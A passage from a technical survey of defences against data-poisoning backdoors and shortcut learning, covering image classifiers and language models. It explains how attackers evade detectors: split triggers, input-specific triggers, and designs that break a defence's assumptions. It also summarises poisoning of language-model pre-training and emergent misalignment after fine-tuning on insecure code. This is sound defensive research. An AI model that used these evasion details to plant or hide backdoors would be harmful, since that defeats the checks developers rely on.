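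Attackers can also weaken the signature by using several triggers. When 500 poisoned images were divided among three different single-pixel triggers, the attack still succeeded 97.0% of the time with the spectral signatures defense, compared with 0.0% with SPECTRE.

The methods that SPECTRE outperformed did much better in their own papers. Tran and colleagues removed most of the poisoned images even when the class contained only 250 of them, possibly because some of their triggers were larger shapes. Chen and colleagues used simpler images. In the comparison above, activation clustering also removed images at random from one of its two groups, up to a fixed number, instead of removing the whole group. All these results depend on the trigger, the network and the removal rule.

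### Triggers that differ from input to input

In these tests, every poisoned example had one of a few fixed triggers. An attacker can instead train a second network to give each image its own trigger, which does not work on other images. The poisoned examples then have less in common, and the hypothesis is harder to defend.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, found that activation clustering failed on attacks whose trigger varies from input to input. They trained 43 models on German traffic signs, each with one of its 43 classes poisoned. Activation clustering flagged 32 of the 43 poisoned classes, along with about 500 clean ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of poisoned classes found, was 11.1%, compared with 92.5% for fixed triggers.

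Their own method, Beatrix, scored 91.1% on the varying triggers. It uses Gram matrices to record which channels (the outputs of a layer's filters) are active in the same places within an image. Beatrix learns the normal range of each matrix entry from about 30 clean images per class, then measures how far a new image falls outside those ranges. This first step is not a relational signal, because it compares channels within a single image rather than comparing images with one another.

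The second step is. To decide whether a class is poisoned, Beatrix compares the flagged examples P with the remaining ones Q, using a statistic based on

average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

where k is the RBF kernel. The result is large when examples resemble their own group more than the other, which is the relational hypothesis in a single formula. But Beatrix also classified individual images without this step, with an F1 score of 99.8%, so the comparison of channels probably does most of the work.

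The best competing method in the same test, MNTD, scored 69.4%. It evaluates whole models instead of classes, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

### The influence graph

In *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) reason that the model learns a specific rule from the poisoned examples and more general rules from the clean ones. Removing one poisoned example should therefore affect another poisoned example more than removing a clean example affects another clean one.

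Their method has three steps. First, they use influence functions to estimate how removing each training example would change the model's score for the correct label on every other example. For text, they calculate the influence on each word of the other example and keep the largest value, because a trigger may be a single word. They then average the influence of example i on example j with that of j on i, which gives a symmetric matrix. They treat this matrix as a graph in which each example is a point and each pair is joined by a weighted line.

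The last step is to find the group of points with the highest average weight between them. With no limit on size, the answer would always be the single most strongly linked pair. Sun and colleagues therefore fix the size of the group at the number of poisoned examples, which they assume the defender knows. (They suggest tuning it on separate data otherwise.) Finding the best group exactly is not feasible for large datasets, so they use two approximations:

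- **Greedy search** starts with the strongest pair and repeatedly adds the example that keeps the average highest.
- **Agglomerative search** starts with every example on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union has the highest average.

Agglomerative search worked better in every test. The table gives attack success after each defence and retraining, with 5% poisoning for CIFAR-10 and 10% for SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. "Single influence" is a gradient-based method that scores examples one at a time, and "graph" is the agglomerative version:

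| Trigger | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Single influence | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed pixels | 93.4% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, natural feature | 93.4% | 87.6% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 82.6% | 41.1% |
| CIFAR-10, differs by input | 93.4% | 91.4% | 90.5% | 88.0% | 84.3% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, two mixed images | 93.4% | 87.8% | 85.4% | 86.1% | 75.5% | 34.7% |
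| SST2, inserted word | 98.6% | 24.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| SST2, synonym | 98.4% | 74.2% | 78.9% | 77.5% | 68.1% | 16.7% |
| SST2, sentence structure | 97.7% | 90.8% | 84.2% | 81.5% | 77.3% | 14.6% |

Every method defeats the fixed pixel trigger, so results on that test are no reason to choose the graph. The methods differ on less obvious triggers. In the last row, the attacker paraphrases sentences to fit a particular grammatical template, so there is no suspicious word to find. Two defences that search for out-of-place words reduced the inserted-word attack to about 8% but left this one at 95% or more.

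The single-influence column is the most informative comparison, because that method also uses gradients but scores each example separately. The graph beats it by a wide margin on every trigger except the fixed pixels. This is some of the best evidence that relations between examples contain information that individual scores miss. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two methods calculate influence differently and the single version also uses earlier checkpoints.

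An attack that still works 57.2% of the time is a serious threat, even though that is an improvement on 90.5%. The undefended success rate is exactly 93.4% for four very different image attacks, which would be a strange coincidence if each figure came from a separate experiment. In another table, which varies the poisoning rate, the row labelled SST2 has the same numbers as an earlier row for AG News, a set of news articles. These may be only clerical errors, but they make independent replication more important.

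Computing time is another obstacle, which Sun and colleagues describe as prohibitive for large training sets. The search takes on the order of εN³ operations, where N is the number of training examples and ε is the share that is poisoned. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoned, this is about 6 × 10¹² operations. A million examples at the same poisoning rate would take 8,000 times as many.

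### The losses that fall first

Another defence takes much less compute and doesn't compare examples. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned by one of nine attacks. In every case, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, because a trigger that always predicts the same label is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. For six of the nine attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost 0 after two passes through the data.

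Removing the images with the lowest loss is not enough, though. Some poisoned images still have a high loss early on, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the defender can't afford to miss many. After about 20 passes, many clean images also have a low loss. Li, Koren and colleagues therefore widen the gap during the first stage of training by replacing each example's loss ℓ with

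sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

Training reduces the loss on an image as usual when it is above 0.5 and raises it when it is below 0.5. The loss on clean images tends to stay near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images drops so quickly that it falls below 0.5 anyway. The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the second stage, the model continues to learn from the other 99% while training raises the loss on the 1%, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

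The defender does not have to find every poisoned image. Setting aside 1% of the training set was enough even when half of it was poisoned. Across ten attacks, the resulting models were almost as accurate as models trained on clean data, and the attacks succeeded about as often as random guessing would.

This loss-based signal has the advantage of following training over time, while activation clustering, SPECTRE and the influence graph all examine one finished model. It also needs no N × N matrix. An attacker's best response may be a trigger that is harder to learn, and the loss did fall somewhat more slowly for two of the attacks that work on the network's internal features. But harder triggers usually weaken the attack or require more poisoned examples.

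The method is less suited to very rare poisoning. If only 50 of 50,000 images are poisoned, the lowest 1% contains 500 images, and at least 450 of them are clean. Training would then make the model unlearn the clean images too. Li, Koren and colleagues assume that the share set aside is much smaller than the share poisoned, and a defender may not know whether this is true.

Similarities between images might help here, because 50 images with the same trigger should be more tightly linked than 450 images that are merely easy. Searching 500 images for a linked group takes far less work than searching 50,000. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Li, Koren and colleagues tested this combination or compared the influence graph directly with Anti-Backdoor Learning.

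### When activations do not separate

The activation-based methods work only if poisoned and clean examples are distinguishable in some layer, which is not guaranteed. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, point out that an attacker who knows about such a defence can design an attack that violates its assumption. Late in training, class collapse can also remove the separation, even if the attacker does nothing to cause it.

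Chen and colleagues expected this to be difficult, because the attacker controls some of the data but not the network or how the defender trains it. That now looks too optimistic, but the relational hypothesis doesn't depend on activations. An attack works only if training on poisoned examples changes the model's answers to other inputs with the trigger, so a successful attack must leave some trace in how examples affect one another. The influence graph relies on this trace, although influence functions may measure it badly.

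### A hat as a trigger

Khaddaj and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a backdoor may be no different from an ordinary feature of the data. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. Each altered picture was still correctly labelled, and a dataset could easily contain pictures of cats in hats by chance.

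Natural features can act like backdoors even when no attacker planted them. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet model more likely to predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 model more likely to predict "deer". Without further assumptions, no algorithm can separate backdoors from natural features, because the difference lies in someone's intentions and not in the data.

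Every defence therefore makes an assumption, whether or not its designers state it. Activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples are separate in the activations. Other methods assume that triggers are small, or that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure the strength of a feature by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example:

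strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the average output after training on exactly k examples with the feature. Their defence of this assumption is that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender should be more worried about that one.

Another relational method resembles the influence graph but uses actual retraining. It trains 100,000 networks on random halves of the data and fits a linear model that predicts the output on each example from which other examples were in the training set. The coefficients form an example-by-example matrix. The method then searches this matrix for the group with the largest total effect on its own members, after correcting for how much the data in general affects each member. The search starts from random groups and swaps examples in and out, and the images that appear most often in the resulting groups get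 the highest scores. Unlike Sun and colleagues' method, this one tries several group sizes, so it does not require knowing the exact number of poisoned images.

The next table gives the accuracy on images with the trigger after removing the suspicious training images and retraining. Higher is better here. In the clean-label attacks, every poisoned image really belongs to the class on its label. ISPL is the defence that makes the assumption about accuracy on clean examples:

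| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Retraining matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 1.5%, second trial | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 45.3% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Clean labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean labels, simpler attack, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

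The retraining matrix worked in all eight settings that Khaddaj and colleagues tested, including these four. This is strong evidence that poisoned examples affect one another unusually strongly, because it comes from actual retraining rather than an approximation. But ISPL did slightly better in most settings without training 100,000 networks. ISPL also uses the effects of examples on one another, but at the level of groups.

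Activation clustering and SPECTRE easily defended against a fixed trigger in Sun and colleagues' tests, but they hardly helped against wrong labels. So the claim that any method can handle simple triggers is too strong.

The method failed with wrong labels and 5% poisoning. The trigger's measured strength was almost 0, and the AUROC for finding the poisoned images from it was only 0.61. Each network was trained on a random half of the data, which still contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. An influence function also estimates the effect of a small change to the full training set, so it could underestimate the links between poisoned examples when there are many of them, which is when the attack would be strongest.

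The argument about hats is less discouraging for a developer than it sounds, because a developer probably wants to know if a model calls everything with a hat a cat, whether the cause is an attacker or an accident. A similarity matrix can show which pictures are linked, and a person can look at them and decide what to do.

### From images to language models

Sun and colleagues' text experiments used BERT and a small translation model. Nearly all these defences depend on labels, which are lost in the move to large language models. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for odd examples within one class, but pre-training text has no classes. In fine-tuning data, a defender could instead group examples with similar responses, such as refusals or insults, and look for a tightly linked subgroup in each group. This would work best if the attacker always wanted the same kind of answer.

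Some code models have tasks with fixed labels, which supply the classes that Tran and colleagues' method needs. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to such models and reports that every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

Pre-training attacks can use a far smaller share of the training data. The 250 poisoned documents used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model were only 0.00016% of its training tokens. In CIFAR-10, 250 images are 0.5% of the training set, about 3,000 times as large a share. Souly and colleagues' main finding is that the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow, so the share shrinks.

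This is a serious problem for methods that depend on the poisoned documents' share of the training set. If Tran and colleagues' condition applied to the whole set, the poisoned documents would have to be about 1,900σ from the rest. Sampling doesn't solve the problem. If the poisoned documents are of average length, the training set contains about 156 million documents, and a random million would include one or two poisoned ones on average. At least two are needed to see any link between them, and the chance of getting that many is about 48%. Comparing all 156 million documents with one another would take about 10¹⁶ comparisons.

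A method is more likely to work if it depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training set. However large the training set, the closest neighbours of each poisoned document may still be among the other 249. Search engines find approximate nearest neighbours without comparing every pair. A developer could do the same with activations to find small, unusually tight groups of documents, then calculate influence only for those groups. The search would also find many harmless groups, such as copies of the same licence or web template. The proportions are more manageable in fine-tuning, where 250 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000 make up 2.5%, which is within the range of the image experiments.

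### A monitor without the trigger

All the relational methods above included the poisoned examples in their matrix. If the probe set contains only ordinary prompts, the similarities between them may barely change, and then no choice of kernel or threshold would help detect the backdoor.

A developer who runs the training can avoid this by drawing some probes from the training data. Examples whose loss falls unusually early are much more likely than a random sample to include backdoored ones. The developer could add these examples to the probe set and see whether they become linked at later checkpoints. Early checkpoints also help because class collapse has not yet set in.

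Someone who receives only the finished model has fewer options. Reading the weights does not fully solve the problem, since Watch the Weights flags a backdoor only when given a triggered input, and TRACE mostly missed backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner tries to recover poisoned examples that the model memorized, and these could supply the missing probes.

The remaining option is to detect the trigger when it appears in use. Beatrix can do this with as few as eight clean images per class, even if some poisoned images are mixed in. It was less accurate on text. On a BERT model that detects toxic comments, with a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 89.8% of inputs in which the attacker had replaced letters with lookalikes. It caught 75.2% when the trigger was a natural-sounding sentence that another language model wrote for each input.

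## Shortcuts

A hat that happens to appear in many cat pictures is a shortcut, unlike a backdoor, which an attacker adds on purpose. In both cases, the model should link the pictures that share the cue. But a shortcut usually covers most of a class, so the examples to look for are the exceptions, such as a cow on sand or a camel on grass. If the model relies on the background, it should treat a camel on grass more like a cow on grass than like other camels.

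### Why the simpler cue wins

A cue that predicts the label harms a model only if it is easier to learn than the real task. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning from Failure* with coloured handwritten digits in which colour and digit matched 99% of the time. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on a test where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, so it had not relied on the digits.

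With the harmful cue, the loss on digits with the usual colour quickly fell to almost 0. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only after the other loss was close to 0. With the harmless cue, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved something similar for wide two-layer networks. Early in training, the contributions of the real feature and the cue to the output grow steadily, at rates proportional to

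real feature: ‖v‖² × n_class / n

cue: ‖s‖² × (n_with − n_against) / n

where ‖v‖ and ‖s‖ are the strengths of the two features in the input, n_class is the size of the class, n_with is the number of its members with the cue, n_against is the number of examples with the cue in the other class, and n is the size of the training set.

Take 100 cows and 100 camels, with 95 cows on grass and 95 camels on sand, and suppose the background is twice as strong as the animal. The animal contributes 1 × 100/200 = 0.5 and the background 4 × (95 − 5)/200 = 1.8. If a positive output means "cow", the early outputs are proportional to:

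| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Camel | +1.3 | −2.3 |

The cow on grass is 1.0 from the camel on grass and 3.6 from the cow on sand, so the pictures are grouped by background rather than by animal. The cow on sand is also moving towards the wrong answer, which would explain why the loss on exceptions rises at first.

The network may never correct this, because of an effect that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named gradient starvation. The gradient from each picture contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. The same factor makes memorised wrong labels hard to detect with self-influence. Once the background alone has raised p from 0.5 to 0.99 on ordinary pictures of cows, the gradient from those pictures is 50 times smaller, so they teach the network little about what a cow looks like.

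*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines feature 1 as starving feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 in the data reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens when the two features overlap slightly and feature 1 is stronger. The proof uses the infinite-width setting, in which the tangent kernel stays constant. A network can therefore learn a shortcut without any change in its tangent kernel, and a monitor that tracked only the kernel would miss it.

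*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested the extreme case, in which every feature predicts the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features across the test examples left the AUROC at 1.00, while scrambling only the simplest feature reduced it to about 0.5. But Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly synthetic data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. In natural photographs, it can be hard to tell in advance which cue is simplest.

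### Clusters of activations

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presents GEORGE, a method that looks for hidden groups within each class. GEORGE trains an ordinary model, takes the last hidden layer's activations, compresses them with UMAP and clusters each class separately. It then trains a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues, concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

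There is good reason to expect this to work. If the activations for cows on grass and cows on sand had the same distribution, the model would be equally accurate on both, so a gap in accuracy means the two groups are at least partly separable.

GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds, the benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is the cue, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to only 53.7%. The worst group in CelebA is blond men, who make up under 1% of the training set.

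Monitoring requires the clusters but no retraining. For the ordinary Waterbirds model, overall accuracy was 97.3%, but accuracy on the worst cluster was 76.8%. The cluster figure overestimates the true worst-group accuracy of 63.3%, but it would still have alerted a developer who had no background labels.

Clustering the activations of BiT, a separate pre-trained network, raised GEORGE's worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 87.3%. Using a separate network helps correct a model but is less useful for monitoring one, because BiT's similarities show which groups exist in the data but not which ones the monitored model has learned to use.

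### Clusters of early outputs

Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, clusters the examples in each class by the model's outputs after one or two passes through the data. It then restarts training and samples examples from small clusters more often. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA.

SPARE outperforms GEORGE mostly because its groups are better. When Yang and colleagues applied group DRO to SPARE's clusters, accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.6%, compared with 76.2% with GEORGE's clusters.

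With two classes, it is debatable whether SPARE uses a relational signal, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs, and clustering a class by output is nearly the same as splitting it by loss. With more classes, the outputs contain more information than the loss. In a five-class version of the coloured digits, exceptions with different colours formed separate clusters, which a single loss per example could not have shown reliably.

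The researchers also used SPARE to find a shortcut that nobody had planted. They looked at clusters from a few early checkpoints of a model trained on a nine-class subset of ImageNet. One cluster of insects consisted of pictures with green leaves, and the model often mistook frogs for insects. When the researchers labelled the backgrounds, SPARE turned out to have identified 92.8% of the exceptions, compared with 85.4% for GEORGE, even though they had used the new labels to tune GEORGE.

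### Clusters of explanation maps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) compares the reasons for a model's decisions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made a heatmap for each picture showing how much each pixel contributed to the decision. They then computed the similarity between every pair of heatmaps and used the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix to cluster the heatmaps.

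For pictures of horses, the researchers found that an older kind of classifier used four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two relied on a source tag in the corner, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". SpRAy also showed that a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding around the picture, which the researchers had missed when they inspected the heatmaps by hand.

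Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions. Most of their tests used 1,000 images, with training and validation sets combined, and as few as ten exceptions in a class. SpRAy worked well when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. When the cue was the opacity of a watermark, only 20% of the images in one supposed group of exceptions belonged there. When the cue was gender in CelebA, they could not get usable groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand on a map of the images, already knowing what they were looking for.

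In CelebA, SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count this as a failure because they wanted gender labels, but they suspect that background colour had also become correlated with hair colour in their sample. If the model was using background colour, SpRAy had found a real shortcut, but they had no labels for it and could not check.

### Early mistakes

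Other methods need no comparison between examples. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a model briefly and lists the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model, counting each of those examples many times. If the first model has learned mainly the shortcut, most exceptions to the shortcut should be on the list.

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks at once. The first uses a loss that favours examples it already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. The second gives each example the weight

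loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

Each example's weight is its first loss divided by the sum of its two losses. A cow on sand with losses of 2.0 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, while a cow on grass with losses of 0.05 and 0.2 gets 0.2. On coloured digits, where the colour matched the digit in 99.5% of examples, this weighting raised accuracy on the balanced test from 35.3% to 63.4%.

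How well do early mistakes identify the exceptions? The next table compares JTT's list with GEORGE's best-matching clusters on Waterbirds. Some of the JTT figures are estimates from the group sizes and from how much more often each group appeared on the list than in the data:

| Exceptions | Method | Share found | Share of selected birds of that type that are exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | GEORGE | At least 91% | At least 19% |
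| Waterbirds on land | JTT | 88% | About 27% |
| Landbirds on water | GEORGE | At least 93% | At least 33% |
| Landbirds on water | JTT | About 37% | About 95% |

GEORGE found many more of the landbirds on water than JTT did, but its clusters also contained more ordinary birds. The two methods had similar results for waterbirds on land. A developer who wants to inspect a few suspicious pictures would probably prefer JTT's list, while GEORGE's wider coverage would be better for estimating the model's accuracy on exceptions.

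Mistakes can also have other causes. More than half of the examples on JTT's list were waterbirds on water, where the background was helpful. Liu and colleagues think this is because waterbirds are the rarer class.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for how many mistakes should be exceptions. If a share ρ of examples fits the shortcut and the model departs from the shortcut on a share ε, exceptions make up

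(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

of the mistakes. With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%. With ε = 0.2, it would be only 17%. Their own method, neural classification trees (NCT), repeatedly splits each class into examples that the model gets right and wrong. One split put 82.2% of the landbirds on water into the "hard" branch. They warn that the method fails if the exceptions are themselves easy to learn.

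### Who needs group labels

A group label records both the class and the cue, such as "waterbird on land". Some methods that don't train on these labels still use them to choose settings, which means that someone must already know what the shortcut is. The table gives worst-group accuracy from the comparisons by Yang and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues. ExMap is a 2024 method that, like SpRAy, clusters explanation heatmaps:

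| Method | Signal | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| GEORGE | Relational, activations | None | 76.2% | 54.9% |
| ExMap | Relational, heatmaps | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| NCT | Loss-based, mistakes | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| SPARE | Early outputs | To choose when to cluster | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| LfF | Loss-based | To choose settings | 78.0% | 77.2% |
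| JTT | Loss-based, mistakes | To choose settings | 83.1% | 81.5% |
| Group DRO | None, groups given | All training examples | 89.9% | 88.9% |

Differences of a few points mean little because many of the figures come from separate papers. For example, JTT's own paper reports 86.7% on Waterbirds. Neither relational nor loss-based methods are clearly better. Among the methods that use no group labels, ExMap scores highest on Waterbirds and NCT scores highest on CelebA.

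The older loss-based methods depend heavily on the labels. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of using labels, JTT fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, and LfF fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. But 119 labelled pictures were enough for JTT to reach 86.9% on Waterbirds.

Relational methods may have a larger advantage when there are several shortcuts. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object predict the kind of car. SPARE reached 76.9% there. JTT reached 55.8%, partly because correcting one shortcut made the model rely more on the other. However, GEORGE reached only 35.2%.

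### Text and reward models

Early mistakes are less informative on text. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading cue. The worst group made up 1.0% of the training set and 2.2% of JTT's list, whereas on Waterbirds the worst group's share rose from 1.2% to 19.1%. JTT improved worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 67.9% to 72.6%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. On online comments, where mentions of particular groups of people predict the label "toxic", JTT improved worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3% and group DRO reached 69.9%, but balancing the two labels worked about as well as group DRO.

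Garg and colleagues leave language to future work. *Patterning in Practice* diagnoses a reward model's preference for long answers, which is encouraging, but it uses susceptibilities and doesn't test whether similarities between answers would have revealed the preference. A direct test would need short good answers and long bad ones, to see whether the model groups answers by quality or by length.

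### Same activations, different decisions

Activations that group examples by background don't prove that the model uses the background to decide. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) shows this by freezing every layer of a trained model except the last, then retraining that layer on data with equal numbers from each group. *SAGE* (2026) lists DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 92.9%, compared with the 60% to 73% that ordinary training reaches in the papers above.

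Since the earlier layers are frozen, the last hidden layer's activations and their similarity matrix are exactly the same before and after, so CKA between the two models is 1. A monitor that uses only those activations could not detect the change, even though one model relies on the background much more than the other. Representations are also biased towards simple features, so the background may dominate the matrix even in a model that mostly uses the animal.

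Gradients, losses and explanation maps all depend on the last layer, so similarities built from them can change when that layer does. This is a strong reason to prefer them to activations for detecting shortcuts, or at least to check the outputs too.

### Every cow on grass

All the methods above rely on exceptions in the training data. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, as in the first example, a model that uses only the animal and one that uses only the background produce the same training matrix. Neither model makes any mistakes on this data, so mistakes can't be used to distinguish them either.

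To tell the models apart, add two cows on sand and two camels on grass to a probe set with two ordinary pictures of each animal. In each cell below, the first number is the similarity if the model uses the animal, and the second is the similarity if it uses the background:

| | Cows, grass | Camels, sand | Cows, sand | Camels, grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows, grass | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | **1 / 0** | **0 / 1** |
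| Camels, sand | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | **0 / 1** | **1 / 0** |
| Cows, sand | **1 / 0** | **0 / 1** | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Camels, grass | **0 / 1** | **1 / 0** | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Only the bold cells differ, and they all compare an ordinary picture with a counterexample. A probe set of only counterexamples would therefore be as uninformative as the training set. One measure of the difference is the average similarity between pictures that share only the animal, minus the average between pictures that share only the background. It is 1 for a model that uses only the animal and −1 for one that uses only the background.

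Two counterexamples of each kind can illustrate the pattern but are too few to test it. There are only six ways to choose which two of the four are the cows, so even a perfect pattern has a p-value of 1/6. With five of each kind, there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004.

The designer also has to suspect that the model uses the background in order to test for it. If the model instead relies on a colour cast from the camera, and one camera took all the cow pictures, the matrix will group the probes by animal and show no sign of the shortcut. Testing ten suspected cues in every combination would take 2,048 kinds of picture for two classes. Changing one cue at a time takes only 22, but could miss cues that matter only together.

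Outside information can replace some of this guesswork. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) guides training with the broader category that the classes share. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.6% when 95% of the training images had backgrounds that matched the bird's class, and 83.0% when all of them did.

Delzer and Bender describe another approach, counterfactual knowledge distillation. They say it is the only one of their five correction methods that can work when the cue is perfectly correlated with the true answer. An image generator changes a picture slightly until the model changes its answer, and a person judges whether the true answer has changed too. In one case, the generator made a watermark bolder instead of adding a smile, and the model's answer changed to "smiling". This produces counterexamples without anyone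 having to name the cue first. In their experiments, a model trained on balanced data stood in for the person. The method raised average accuracy across groups from 51.3% to 79.6% on one set of smiling faces, but did not help on one set of cancer images.

### Shortcut or useful feature?

A grouping alone can't show that a feature is a shortcut, because that also depends on the task. A model that groups the coloured digits by colour has failed if it was meant to name the digit, but succeeded if it was meant to name the colour. The pictures and the similarity matrix could be identical in both cases. The grouping may also depend on how the monitor measures it. With the loss kernel, images had neighbours of the same colour at one sampler setting and of the same kind at another.

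Some groups differ only in difficulty. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, GEORGE separated harmless lesions with a coloured patch, a misleading cue, from those without one. It often also separated out lesions that had needed a biopsy, which were simply harder to diagnose. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that differences in difficulty can lead to differences in accuracy between groups, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut.

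Someone who knows the subject therefore has to look at the groups. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), which applies SpRAy to brain scans, notes that the highlighted features may or may not be clinically relevant. Pasting the tag onto the Ferrari proved that the horse classifier relied on the tag, but deciding whether such reliance is a mistake also requires knowing where the model will be used. Grass, for example, may be a good cue for a camera fixed above one pasture but a bad one for a camera on a beach. *Gradient Starvation* points out that ignoring weaker features can even prevent overfitting if the dominant feature stays reliable.

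## Shifts in values after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects that are absent from its training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, paired with answers that contained security flaws the user was not told about. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for if it had one wish. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. Insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class, the fine-tuned model hardly ever gave misaligned answers.

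A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30 for alignment.

The effect depends on the model and the data. Betley and colleagues' dataset of number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, had almost no effect on any of the four models that Nghiem and colleagues tested. Good advice can also cause some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected chemistry questions from an online forum, along with the most upvoted and most downvoted answer to each. Training on either the upvoted or the downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more.

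### What a relational monitor would look for

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice. The probe set could contain both harmful and sound advice on medicine and other subjects. The original model probably groups these texts mostly by subject. If it learns to give harmful advice in general, the harmful medical answers should move closer to harmful answers about marriage or money, and further from sound medical advice. If it learns only to give bad medical advice, the links between medicine and other subjects should change much less. Influence would measure these links more directly than activations would.

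Direct tests of this prediction are hard to find, and the closest studies rank training examples instead of judging checkpoints. *Follow the Gradient* compares the gradients of insecure code with those of harmful answers. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* filters training data by approximate influence and retrains. Training on the high-scoring examples caused more misalignment than training on the low-scoring ones. Influence correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the advice was, but filtering by those qualities worked less well. The scores therefore seem to contain information that is hard to get by reading the advice. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer could not reuse one model's ranking on another.

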